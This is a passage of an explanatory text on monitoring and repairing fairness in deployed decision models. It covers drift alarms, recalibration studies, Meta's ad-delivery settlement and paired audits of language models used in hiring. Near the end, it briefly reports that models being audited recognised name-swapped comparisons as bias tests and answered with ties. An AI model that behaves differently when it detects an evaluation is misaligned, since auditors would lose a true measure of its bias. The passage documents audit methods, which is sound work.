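A lender that refuses every applicant the model flags can't observe whether they would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. It can therefore calculate only the first row, unless it approves a random sample of the flagged applicants.

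*FairMon* (2026) describes a software tool that calculates a fairness measure and plots it over time. A team writes the measure as a short specification and connects a stream of decisions to the tool.

### Late outcomes and missing group data

A loan may take years to repay. Until then, the operator can monitor selection rates and the features of applicants in each group, and use early signs of trouble such as a payment missed in the first six months. The operator should compare loans of the same age. Otherwise, a group with many recent loans will seem to default less often because its members have had less time to default.

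Asiaee and Aryan show that an operator can also estimate a group's current base rate without any new outcomes, by rearranging the selection-rate formula:

p = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The error rates come from older cases with known outcomes. If group B's selection rate has risen to 0.50, the estimate is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.50, which is correct in the first version of the example. In the version where nobody's features changed, the selection rate stays at 0.38 and the formula gives 0.30, although the true base rate is 0.50, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. The formula also magnifies sampling error. If the selection rate is wrong by 5 points, the estimated base rate is wrong by about 8. The estimate is useful as a forecast while outcomes are pending, but it can't replace them.

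These methods require data on each person's group. An operator without it can use the voluntary answers, outside records or estimates described earlier, and should use the same approach in every period. It should also track the share of people whose group is unknown. If that share jumps from 10 to 30 per cent in the month that a gap appears, the gap may be due to a change in who answers the question about their group.

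### How many people each check needs

A monitor compares groups over successive windows, such as months or batches of 1,000 decisions. With selection rates near 0.4 in both groups, the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap depends on the size of the window:

| People in each group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 740 | 5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.5 points |

A lender that receives 100 applications a month from group B would need more than seven months of data to measure the gap to within 5 points. A long window also hides recent changes. If a gap of 10 points opens halfway through, the average gap for the window will be only about 5 points.

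Measuring error rates requires even more people, because they count only those with the relevant outcome. If 70 per cent of applicants repay, a sample of 740 repayers requires about 1,060 applicants in each group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic medical data. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points across 16 diseases but was never statistically significant, because the smallest age group had about 30 people with the disease, too few for the test to reliably detect gaps smaller than about 33 points. Reports of such results should state the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. For very small groups, Ferrara recommends Bayesian methods, which express the uncertainty directly, over the usual large-sample tests.

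### Alerts based on one window at a time

The simplest monitor recalculates the gap in each window of live data and sends an alert if the gap is too large. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, calculates a confidence interval for each window and sends an alert when the interval falls outside an allowed range, according to Narla.

A monitor that judges each window alone can easily miss a moderate gap that persists. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points, the true gap is 14, and each monthly window has 200 people per group. The whole confidence interval lies above the tolerance only if the measured gap exceeds about 20 points, which happens in roughly one month in eight. The other months look acceptable, and the monitor never combines data across months.

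Lowering the threshold brings back the problem of repeated tests. An operator who tests for any gap each month at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check after every decision without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the model flags group B more often. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the auditor multiplies the money by

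1 + λ × (Ŷ_B − Ŷ_A)

Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the person and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the pair. If λ is 0.2, the money grows by a fifth when the model flags only the person from B and shrinks by a fifth when it flags only the person from A. The money doesn't change if both get the same decision.

When the true rates are equal, the bets break even on average, however the auditor chooses λ. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore watch continuously and report a disparity if the money reaches that level. With the selection rates of 0.50 and 0.38 from the earlier example, reaching 20 units would take about 200 pairs on average if the auditor knew the best value of λ, which is 0.24. In practice, the method learns λ from earlier pairs, so it needs more of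 them. It can also learn to bet in the other direction.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeating an ordinary test on each new batch of credit, census and insurance data. Repeating the ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50 per cent. Correcting for the repetition usually made it slower than the betting test. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and usually detected the change sooner than the corrected test.

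The method can also test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, though it becomes much slower when the two are close. The expected number of pairs grows roughly as

1 / (gap − tolerance)²

When the gap is 12 points, a test that tolerates gaps of up to 10 points needs at least 36 times as many pairs as a test that tolerates none. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses a different test with its own stopping rules. It also found that results near the legal threshold were often ambiguous, and that equalized odds was harder to test than selection rates. A betting test may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

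### CUSUM

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over successive windows:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + gap_t − allowance)

The allowance is the gap the operator will tolerate plus a little slack. Narla used an allowance of 0.11, made up of a tolerance of 0.1 and slack of 0.01, and an alarm once the total passed 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 sets it off in the fourth window:

| Window | Gap minus allowance | Running total |
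|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.12, alarm |

A steady gap of 0.25 triggers the alarm at once, and one of 0.12 takes 11 windows. A gap of 0.11 or less never triggers it, so an operator with a tolerance of 0.05 would need a lower allowance. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of equal treatment doesn't offset a later gap.

Narla tried this monitor on the 21 model-dataset pairs from the test of threshold adjustment. It flagged nine models within two steps of release because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of a simulated shift, and never flagged the remaining seven. Narla made each shift a fixed share of the earlier correction, so these results show how the monitor behaves but not which models are more likely to drift in real use.

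The measured gap also varies by chance. Even when there is no true gap, a single window has about a 3 per cent chance of triggering Narla's alarm if selection rates are near 0.4 and each group has 50 people. With 200 people per group, the chance is close to zero.

A CUSUM that runs long enough will give a false alarm, so operators describe it by the average number of windows between false alarms. The betting test limits the chance of ever giving one. It suits an auditor who has to prove that a disparity exists, while CUSUM suits an operator who wants to catch a new problem quickly and can investigate an occasional false alarm.

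### False alarms and who must respond

Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating 48 runs in which a medical model began missing more cases among patients who had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, or no insurance. Each window covered 1,200 patients. They set the alarm at different multiples of the gap's normal variation:

| Alarm level | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | Average windows between false alarms |
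|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 52 |

At the middle setting, the model assessed about 3,000 more patients on average before the alarm sounded. Even at the strictest setting, an operator that tracked 20 separate comparisons would get a false alarm about every two or three windows.

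The errors also clustered by population. Roy and colleagues used three random seeds to generate three sets of patients for each disease. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The seed with most of the missed shifts had the most variable gap before the shift, so the rule had given it the highest alarm level. A hospital that copies another hospital's alarm level may therefore get far more false alarms or missed shifts than it expects. It should set the level using its own data from a stable period, and reset it when its patients change.

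The alarm level depends on how much harm a delay could do. If a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, misses cases in one group for a few weeks, patients could die, so the hospital should accept more false alarms. For a model that recommends training courses, the hospital might wait for stronger evidence.

The monitoring plan should name the person who receives each alarm, the deadline for a response, and who can suspend the model over the objections of the person responsible for it. The person with the power to suspend should be outside the product team, as with the original release. The investigator first checks for errors in the records, a change in the share of people with unknown group membership, or an unannounced update, then compares the groups' features, selection rates and any known outcomes with those from before the alarm. In the meantime, a lender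 could have staff review the refusals that the model would otherwise make automatically. If the investigator dismisses the alarm, they record the reason so that a later auditor can see whether the same alarm keeps returning.

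## Re-tuning a model whose fairness has drifted

When an alert is genuine, the operator needs to find the cause before choosing a repair, because each repair suits a different kind of change. The wrong one can leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

| Response | When it suits | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Before any repair | Stored decisions, features, group data and version numbers | The records can't separate the possible causes, as in Amsterdam |
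| Recalibrate | Scores run too high or too low | Recent outcomes for people at every score | A single correction mostly fits the largest group |
| Move thresholds | The model still ranks people well within each group | Recent scores, plus outcomes if the audit plan uses error rates | One gap narrows and another widens |
| Retrain under the fairness constraint | Features now relate differently to outcomes | Recent features, outcomes and group membership | The new labels are few or biased, and many individual decisions change |
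| Restrict or withdraw | The harm is severe, or no repair passes the audit | Error rates of whatever replaces the model | The replacement is no fairer |

The right fix for the invented lender's model depends on why it drifted. Rising rents increased the recorded debts of people in group B who still repaid, so a given amount of debt now indicates less risk than before. Retraining on recent loans could teach the model this. Adjusting everyone's scores by the same amount would not fix the problem, because group A's scores were already right. If an unannounced update had caused the drift, the lender could have restored the old version.

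### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its scores so that they match recent outcomes again. A common method works with the odds of a score r, which are r / (1 − r), and adjusts their logarithm:

log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score

An intercept correction changes only the intercept a, which moves every score in the same direction. Linear recalibration also changes the slope b, which spreads the scores out or pulls them together. Flexible recalibration fits a curve instead of a straight line.

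Suppose defaults become more common and the odds of default double at every score. A score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, so the corrected odds are 0.50 and the new score is 0.33. This intercept correction keeps people in the same order but changes who crosses a fixed threshold. A lender with a threshold of 0.20 would now refuse everyone whose old score was above 0.11. That may be the right decision if the threshold reflects the cost of a default. But it changes every group's selection and error rates, so the lender needs to measure them again.

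A shared correction works badly when only a small group has changed. Suppose a model predicts a 20 per cent risk for 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. The prediction is still right for group A, but group B's rate has risen to 40 per cent. The overall rate is now 22 per cent, so a shared intercept correction raises the average prediction to 22 per cent. Predictions are then 2 percentage points too high for group A and still 18 points too low for group B. Separate corrections would fix both, but they require enough recent outcomes from group B and knowledge of each person's group when the decision is made.

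### The Veterans Affairs study

The best long-term evidence on recalibration comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. Three random forests, trained on the 2013 cases, predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models resembled a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons offers to surgeons and patients, and did not use race or ethnicity.

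The team then measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, for men and women and for Black and white patients. They compared the original models with versions that they recalibrated whenever a monitor detected that calibration had worsened across all patients. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times, but never retrained a model from scratch.

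Some gaps existed from the start. In 2013 the models missed more of the women who would be readmitted or develop pneumonia, with true positive rates 14 and 18 points lower than for men. They also wrongly flagged men more often, by 9 to 13 points. Over the next ten years, the gaps changed in different ways:

| Measure and groups | Original model | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, women and men | Gap widened | Brought the gap back almost to its initial size |
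| Mortality accuracy, women and men | Gap widened | Slowed the widening |
| Pneumonia accuracy, women and men | Gap widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia accuracy, Black and white patients | Gap widened | Improved accuracy for both groups but left the gap |
| Readmission accuracy, Black and white patients | Gap stayed stable | No effect on the gap |
| Pneumonia calibration, women and men | Gap narrowed | Kept the gap near its initial size |

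Because the complications are rare, accuracy here mostly depends on the number of false positives. About 99 per cent of patients survived, but the mortality model was only 78 per cent accurate at its chosen threshold because it wrongly flagged so many survivors. The widening accuracy gap between the sexes therefore mostly means that false positives became relatively more common among men.

In the last row, the calibration gap narrowed without updates because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same. The updates helped men more than women, which restored the gap. An auditor who looked only at the gap would therefore have preferred the model without updates. Davis and colleagues think the updates probably helped men more because men made up 91 per cent of the cases, as in the example of the shared correction above.

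Recalibration also made the readmission model miss more of the patients who would return to hospital, a change the gaps don't measure. The original model found a growing share of these patients, but the updates lowered that share below its 2013 level. A plausible explanation is that the updates lowered the scores because readmissions had fallen from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent of cases, so fewer patients crossed the fixed threshold of 8.8 per cent.

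The study is exploratory. The team tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1 per cent. There were too few patients of other races to analyse. The results show that an operator can't assume an update meant to improve overall performance will also close a fairness gap, but they don't establish whether separate corrections or full retraining would have worked better.

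### Correcting thresholds without new outcomes

Outcomes can take years to arrive. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for restoring demographic parity in the meantime, using old cases with known outcomes and new cases without them. Like their theorem in the previous section, the method assumes that only the base rates have changed.

1. **Start from calibrated scores.** The operator checks that the old model's scores match the old outcomes in each group, and records each group's old base rate.
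2. **Estimate the new base rates.** The operator can use the selection-rate formula from the previous section. Another method starts with the old base rate, corrects the new applicants' scores with the formula in step 4, and takes the average as the next estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles.
3. **Calculate two weights for each group.** These are w₁ = new base rate / old base rate, and w₀ = (1 − new base rate) / (1 − old base rate).
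4. **Correct each score.** The new score is w₁r / [w₁r + w₀(1 − r)]. If group B's base rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, w₁ is 1.67 and w₀ is 0.71, so a score of 0.30 becomes 0.50.
5. **Find matching thresholds.** For each of a range of possible selection rates, the operator finds the threshold in each group that would select that share of the new applicants.
6. **Choose the selection rate.** The operator estimates the total error for each option and picks the lowest that keeps the gap within the tolerance. A group's estimated error rate is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its new base rate and the other two rates come from the old cases.

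The correction in step 4 doesn't change anyone's rank within their group, so for any given selection rate, the operator would select the same people without it. It is mainly useful in step 6, where it helps estimate how many mistakes each option would cause.

In a test on synthetic data, the method reduced the gap in selection rates from 10.6 to 2.0 percentage points, but accuracy also fell from 82.7 to 81.0 per cent. Matching thresholds on the uncorrected scores reduced the gap almost as much, to 2.3 points. The team needed about 500 new applicants in each group to bring the gap below 5 points.

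The method can undo equalized odds. In the previous section's example, group B's higher base rate raised its selection rate but left its error rates equal to group A's. Suppose the operator now selects 44 per cent of each group:

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 86% | 74% |
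| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 26% | 14% |

The gap in selection rates disappears, but each error rate now differs by 12 points between groups. The same happened in the synthetic test, where the sum of the two error-rate gaps rose from 2.9 to about 15 points. If the audit plan specifies equalized odds and only the base rates have changed, the operator should leave the thresholds unchanged.

If the assumption is wrong, the thresholds will still equalize selection rates, because the operator can observe those directly. But the error estimates may be badly wrong, and the operator won't find out until the outcomes arrive. Asiaee and Aryan tested the method mainly on data they had generated or resampled to satisfy the assumption. The method also needs each applicant's group and applies different thresholds to different groups, which may count as disparate treatment under US law.

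### Retraining and flipped decisions

When the features have changed meaning, the operator usually has to retrain the model. The new training run needs the same fairness constraint as the original, and recent outcomes that aren't limited to people the old model approved. The operator also has to decide how much old data to keep.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four answers to that question. Their models predicted which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar for 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four datasets into six consecutive batches and updated the model after each one. The table shows the average results, with the gap in selection rates for four pairs of groups:

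| Training data for each update | AUC | Sex | Age | Parents' education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 22 points | 15 points | 28 points | 19 points |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 16 points | 18 points | 20 points | 18 points |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 18 points | 13 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 18 points | 12 points | 18 points | 18 points |

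Keeping older data when retraining gave better predictions and usually smaller gaps than never updating. Bilionis and colleagues write that training on the latest batch alone consistently widened the gaps, but their averages don't support this. That strategy had the smallest gap by sex and a smaller gap by education than never updating. All these models were weak predictors.

The study's more useful finding is that up to 7 per cent of individual predictions flipped between high and low risk from one update to the next. These flips can cancel out in a group's totals. If an updated model rejects five people in a group whom the previous version would have accepted, and accepts five others it would have rejected, the group's selection rate stays the same but ten people get a different decision.

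Flips were somewhat more common for girls, older children and children from families with lower incomes or less education. For example, predictions were unstable for 5.4 per cent of children from lower-income families and 3.6 per cent of the others. With 496 participants, this difference amounts to only a few children. A flip can correct an earlier mistake, so once the outcomes are known, an operator should count how many flips were improvements.

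### Updates that preserve a gap

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study whether an auditor could approve a set of possible updates in advance when fairness is measured by the gap in selection rates. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models the company might switch to, such as all random forests of a certain size. The auditor then estimates the current gap and identifies the candidate models with nearly the same gap.

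For M candidate models, the sample size their method needs grows in proportion to

log(8M / δ) / ε²

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many decisions. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 requires only about half as many again if δ is 5 per cent. For infinite sets of models, the sample size depends on how many different patterns of decisions across the two groups the models can produce. Ajarra and Basu prove that this quantity is never larger than the usual measure of how hard the models are to learn, so an auditor can check the gap without reconstructing the model. If the models are flexible enough to produce any pattern at all, however, no finite sample is enough.

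Researchers tested the approach by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was wrong by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS data and 0.8 points on school data. An auditor who wants an estimate accurate to within 1 point would need a larger sample for the COMPAS data.

Preserving a gap is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds. If the current model has a gap of 25 points, every approved update will have one of about 25 points too. The definition also ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that flags 25 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B counts as equivalent to one with those rates reversed. Amsterdam's reversal could have passed such a test if the size of the gap had stayed the same. The guarantee also covers only selection rates in the population that supplied the sample, and that population may have changed.

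### Restricting or withdrawing the model

Some problems are too serious to leave a model running until it is repaired. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a change in patients' symptoms disrupted a model that warned of sepsis. Davis and colleagues report that its alerts rose by 43 per cent and that it was temporarily out of service as a result.

A partial restriction may be enough. The lender could let the model approve loans but send every refusal to a member of staff. An operator can also stop using the model on unfamiliar cases. Bilionis and colleagues, for example, withheld predictions for the children whose data least resembled the training data, up to about 5 per cent of cases. Children from lower-income families lost predictions more often, with 8.4 per cent of them having no prediction for more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. Whether this helps or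 harms them depends on how well doctors manage without the prediction. Operators therefore need to compare how a restriction affects each group.

Before withdrawing a model, the operator should also compare it with the process that would replace it. When Amsterdam stopped its welfare model, applicants went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. The operator should measure the replacement's error rates before an emergency, while there is time to improve it. Permanent withdrawal makes sense if repeated repairs fail the audit, or if the operator can't get the outcome data needed to check them.

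### Auditing each new version

The studies above suggest a routine for every change to a model, including recalibrations and new thresholds:

1. **Record the change.** The team gives the version a number and writes down the diagnosis, what it changed and what result it expects. It keeps the old version ready to restore.
2. **Run both versions on the same people.** One test set should contain recent cases that neither version has used. A second set should stay fixed across versions, because a result can also change when the new cases are easier or harder to predict.
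3. **Compare each group's own rates.** The auditor checks true and false positive rates, selection rates and calibration, including for groups that the update didn't target.
4. **Count the flips in each group.** The auditor counts changes in both directions and, where outcomes are known, how many were corrections.
5. **Apply the original tolerance.** The confidence interval has to fall within it. If the sample is too small, the result is inconclusive.
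6. **Release in stages.** The new version first scores live cases without affecting them, then decides a small share of them. This would have revealed that Amsterdam's threshold was too low before the model affected anyone.
7. **Restart the monitor.** Someone outside the product team approves the release, and the operator sets new alarm levels for the new version.

For the lender, steps 3 and 4 might produce these results:

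| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers wrongly refused, group A | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Repayers wrongly refused, group B | 21 of 60 (35%) | 10 of 60 (16.7%) |
| Gap in false positive rates | 22.5 points | 4.2 points |

The measured gap is now below the lender's tolerance of 5 points, but the lender would need many more records to be confident that the true gap is too. The model still refuses ten people in group A, but if only four of them were also refused before, six creditworthy people have lost a loan and six others have gained one. The lender should be able to explain to the six who lost a loan what changed.

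A full audit of every small change would discourage useful updates. As a compromise, US medical regulators let manufacturers describe planned updates in advance and then make them within agreed limits. Bilionis and colleagues note that few approved AI devices have any reported retraining after release. An operator could adopt a similar rule, with a shorter check for changes already in the audit plan.

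### How Meta corrects its advertising continuously

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a system that re-tunes itself while each advertisement is running, called the Variance Reduction System. It came from a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged in June 2022 that Meta's delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the terms listed on the Justice Department's public case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty available, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build the new system.

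An ad can reach a skewed audience even if the advertiser targets everyone equally. Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an auction between advertisers and ranks the ads by

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta predicts a 3 per cent chance of a click from a man and 2 per cent from a woman. The ad's total value is 0.35 for the man and 0.25 for the woman. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.30 for both, only the man sees the ad.

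The Variance Reduction System corrects this by multiplying the bid. Raising the bid for the woman to 13 makes the total value 0.31, which is enough to win. The system periodically measures the ad's audience and raises or lowers bids to bring that audience closer to the target. It uses the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but doesn't receive the user's race or sex.

The target is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta weights these people by the number of ads they saw, then compares each group's share with its share of the times this ad appeared (its impressions):

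variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

This is different from the usual statistical variance. It is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. With invented figures for one ad:

| Estimated race or ethnicity | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
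| White | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12 per cent. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with a version of BISG.

### Coverage targets and the official review

The settlement doesn't require every ad to meet a limit. It sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below 5 or 10 per cent. Meta reports the results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

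| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated every figure and got the same answers as Meta, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, not from records of individual users. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse simulated 10 million users and 10,000 ads and compared the results of Meta's process with its own calculations. It also made worst-case adjustments for small samples and missing group data. The largest drop was from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target.

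This is good evidence that Meta applied the formula correctly to the totals it reported, but weaker evidence that the totals were right. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data, didn't run test ads and received no information about costs.

They also found three weaknesses in the targets themselves:

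- **The formula counts impressions instead of people.** An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a perfectly balanced audience by this measure.
- **Every ad counts equally.** In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 per cent received 78.9 per cent of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave most impressions uncorrected and still meet an 81 per cent target. The team didn't find that Meta had done this.
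- **Nothing prevents levelling down.** Meta can meet the targets by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that saw it most.

### An outside test of costs and reach

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. The ads promoted hair products, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

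The system reduced racial skew. Variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons without the system, but fell below 10 per cent in all of them with it, and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 comparisons, so there was less to correct.

Across all 36 pairs, the corrected ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02 per cent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less. Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, but it seemed to have much less effect there. When the team labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, about 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without any label.

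The evidence on skew is partly circular. The team couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads, which made those ads likely to be close to the estimate. Still, ads for golf and for hair products are unlikely to have reached similar audiences by chance. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on the estimate, but they come from small, cheap ads in one state. The two ads in each pair also ran on separate audiences, so they may have faced different competition.

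The team then tried a simpler correction, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The main text plots these comparisons but does not give an average gain.

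Budget-splitting is also easier to explain to advertisers, who can't see how Meta's system changes the bids. Housing advertisers can't split budgets by race themselves, because the settlement bars targeting options related to protected characteristics. Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes, although dividing money by race could raise a disparate treatment question. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences. The experiment more strongly supports including a minimum number of people reached in each group in the fairness target, since Meta's system met its target while reaching fewer people.

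### The end of court oversight

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has met the targets since then, or whether anyone still checks. Little had been published even before then. The Justice Department case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with a revision that December. The department last changed its separate compliance page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), in January 2025. Outsiders can test whether the system still works without Meta's cooperation by repeating the paired test, which costs $40 a pair.

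## Checking language models used in decisions

Some employers, lenders and hospitals give applications or case notes to a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, and ask it for a rating or a recommendation. They didn't train the model, which makes a fairness audit harder in four ways:

- They may have no labelled outcomes, so the auditor can't calculate error rates.
- They can't see or change the original training, which rules out reweighing or a training constraint.
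- The model answers in free text and can answer the same question differently each time.
- The supplier can replace the model.

An auditor who has no data on outcomes can construct cases with a known right answer, for example by removing a required licence from one of two identical résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether models pick the better candidate. The main fairness test also uses pairs, but the two applications in each pair are equally good.

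### The paired test

The paired test comes from the audit studies of human employers described earlier. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, proposed using it to audit language models. The steps are:

1. Collect realistic applications and the exact prompt that the organisation will use.
2. Make versions of each application that differ only in the name or another signal of group. Use many names for each group.
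3. Submit each version several times in separate requests. If the model compares candidates, vary their order.
4. Calculate the difference between the versions of each application, then average the differences.
5. Compare repeated answers under the same name, to see how much they vary anyway.

Suppose an employer does this with 400 applications. It asks the model ten times under each name whether to interview the person.

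| | Interviews, White-associated name | Interviews, Black-associated name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 30 points |
| Application 2 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −10 points |
| Average of all 400 | 61% | 58% | 3 points |

The result for application 1 is weak evidence because, if the model recommends an interview 60 per cent of the time under either name, the difference between two sets of ten answers has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 22 points. If the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 24 points, their average has a standard error of only 24 / √400 = 1.2 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. The model probably favours White-associated names, but the employer can't be confident that the gap is within a tolerance of 5 points.

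Asking 100 times instead of ten would halve the standard error to about 0.6 points. Further repeats would reduce it only slightly, because the effect of the name also varies between applications. To reduce it much further, the employer would need more applications.

Auditors can also set the model to give its most likely answer and ask only once. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the Black-associated name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 points. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different decisions:

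χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

A test that finds no disparity may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked their method for this by adding artificial disparities to their data. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

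### What paired tests can miss

A name can suggest a person's class or age as well as race. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) found that race and sex explained nearly all the variation in how often human employers contacted applicants with 76 different first names. This suggests that class differences between names of the same race and sex mattered little to those employers, but the same may not be true of a language model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and co-authors of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the measured bias depended on how the prompt signalled the group.

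The format of the test also affects the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always gave them a tie. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, and usually labeled both kinds of request as bias tests. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race.

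*AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that comparing many groups can make noise look like bias. If eight groups have the same true rate and similar random errors, the measured gap between the highest and lowest will average about 2.5 times what it would with only two groups.

A small average can also hide large effects in particular jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, had several open models choose between an equally qualified man and woman for 332,044 Indian job advertisements. They adjusted each model's threshold so that women received half of the callbacks overall. Most models still recommended women for lower-paid jobs, with a pay gap of about 9 to 57 per cent. Between 21 and 38 per cent of the women would have had to change occupation to match the men's spread across occupations.

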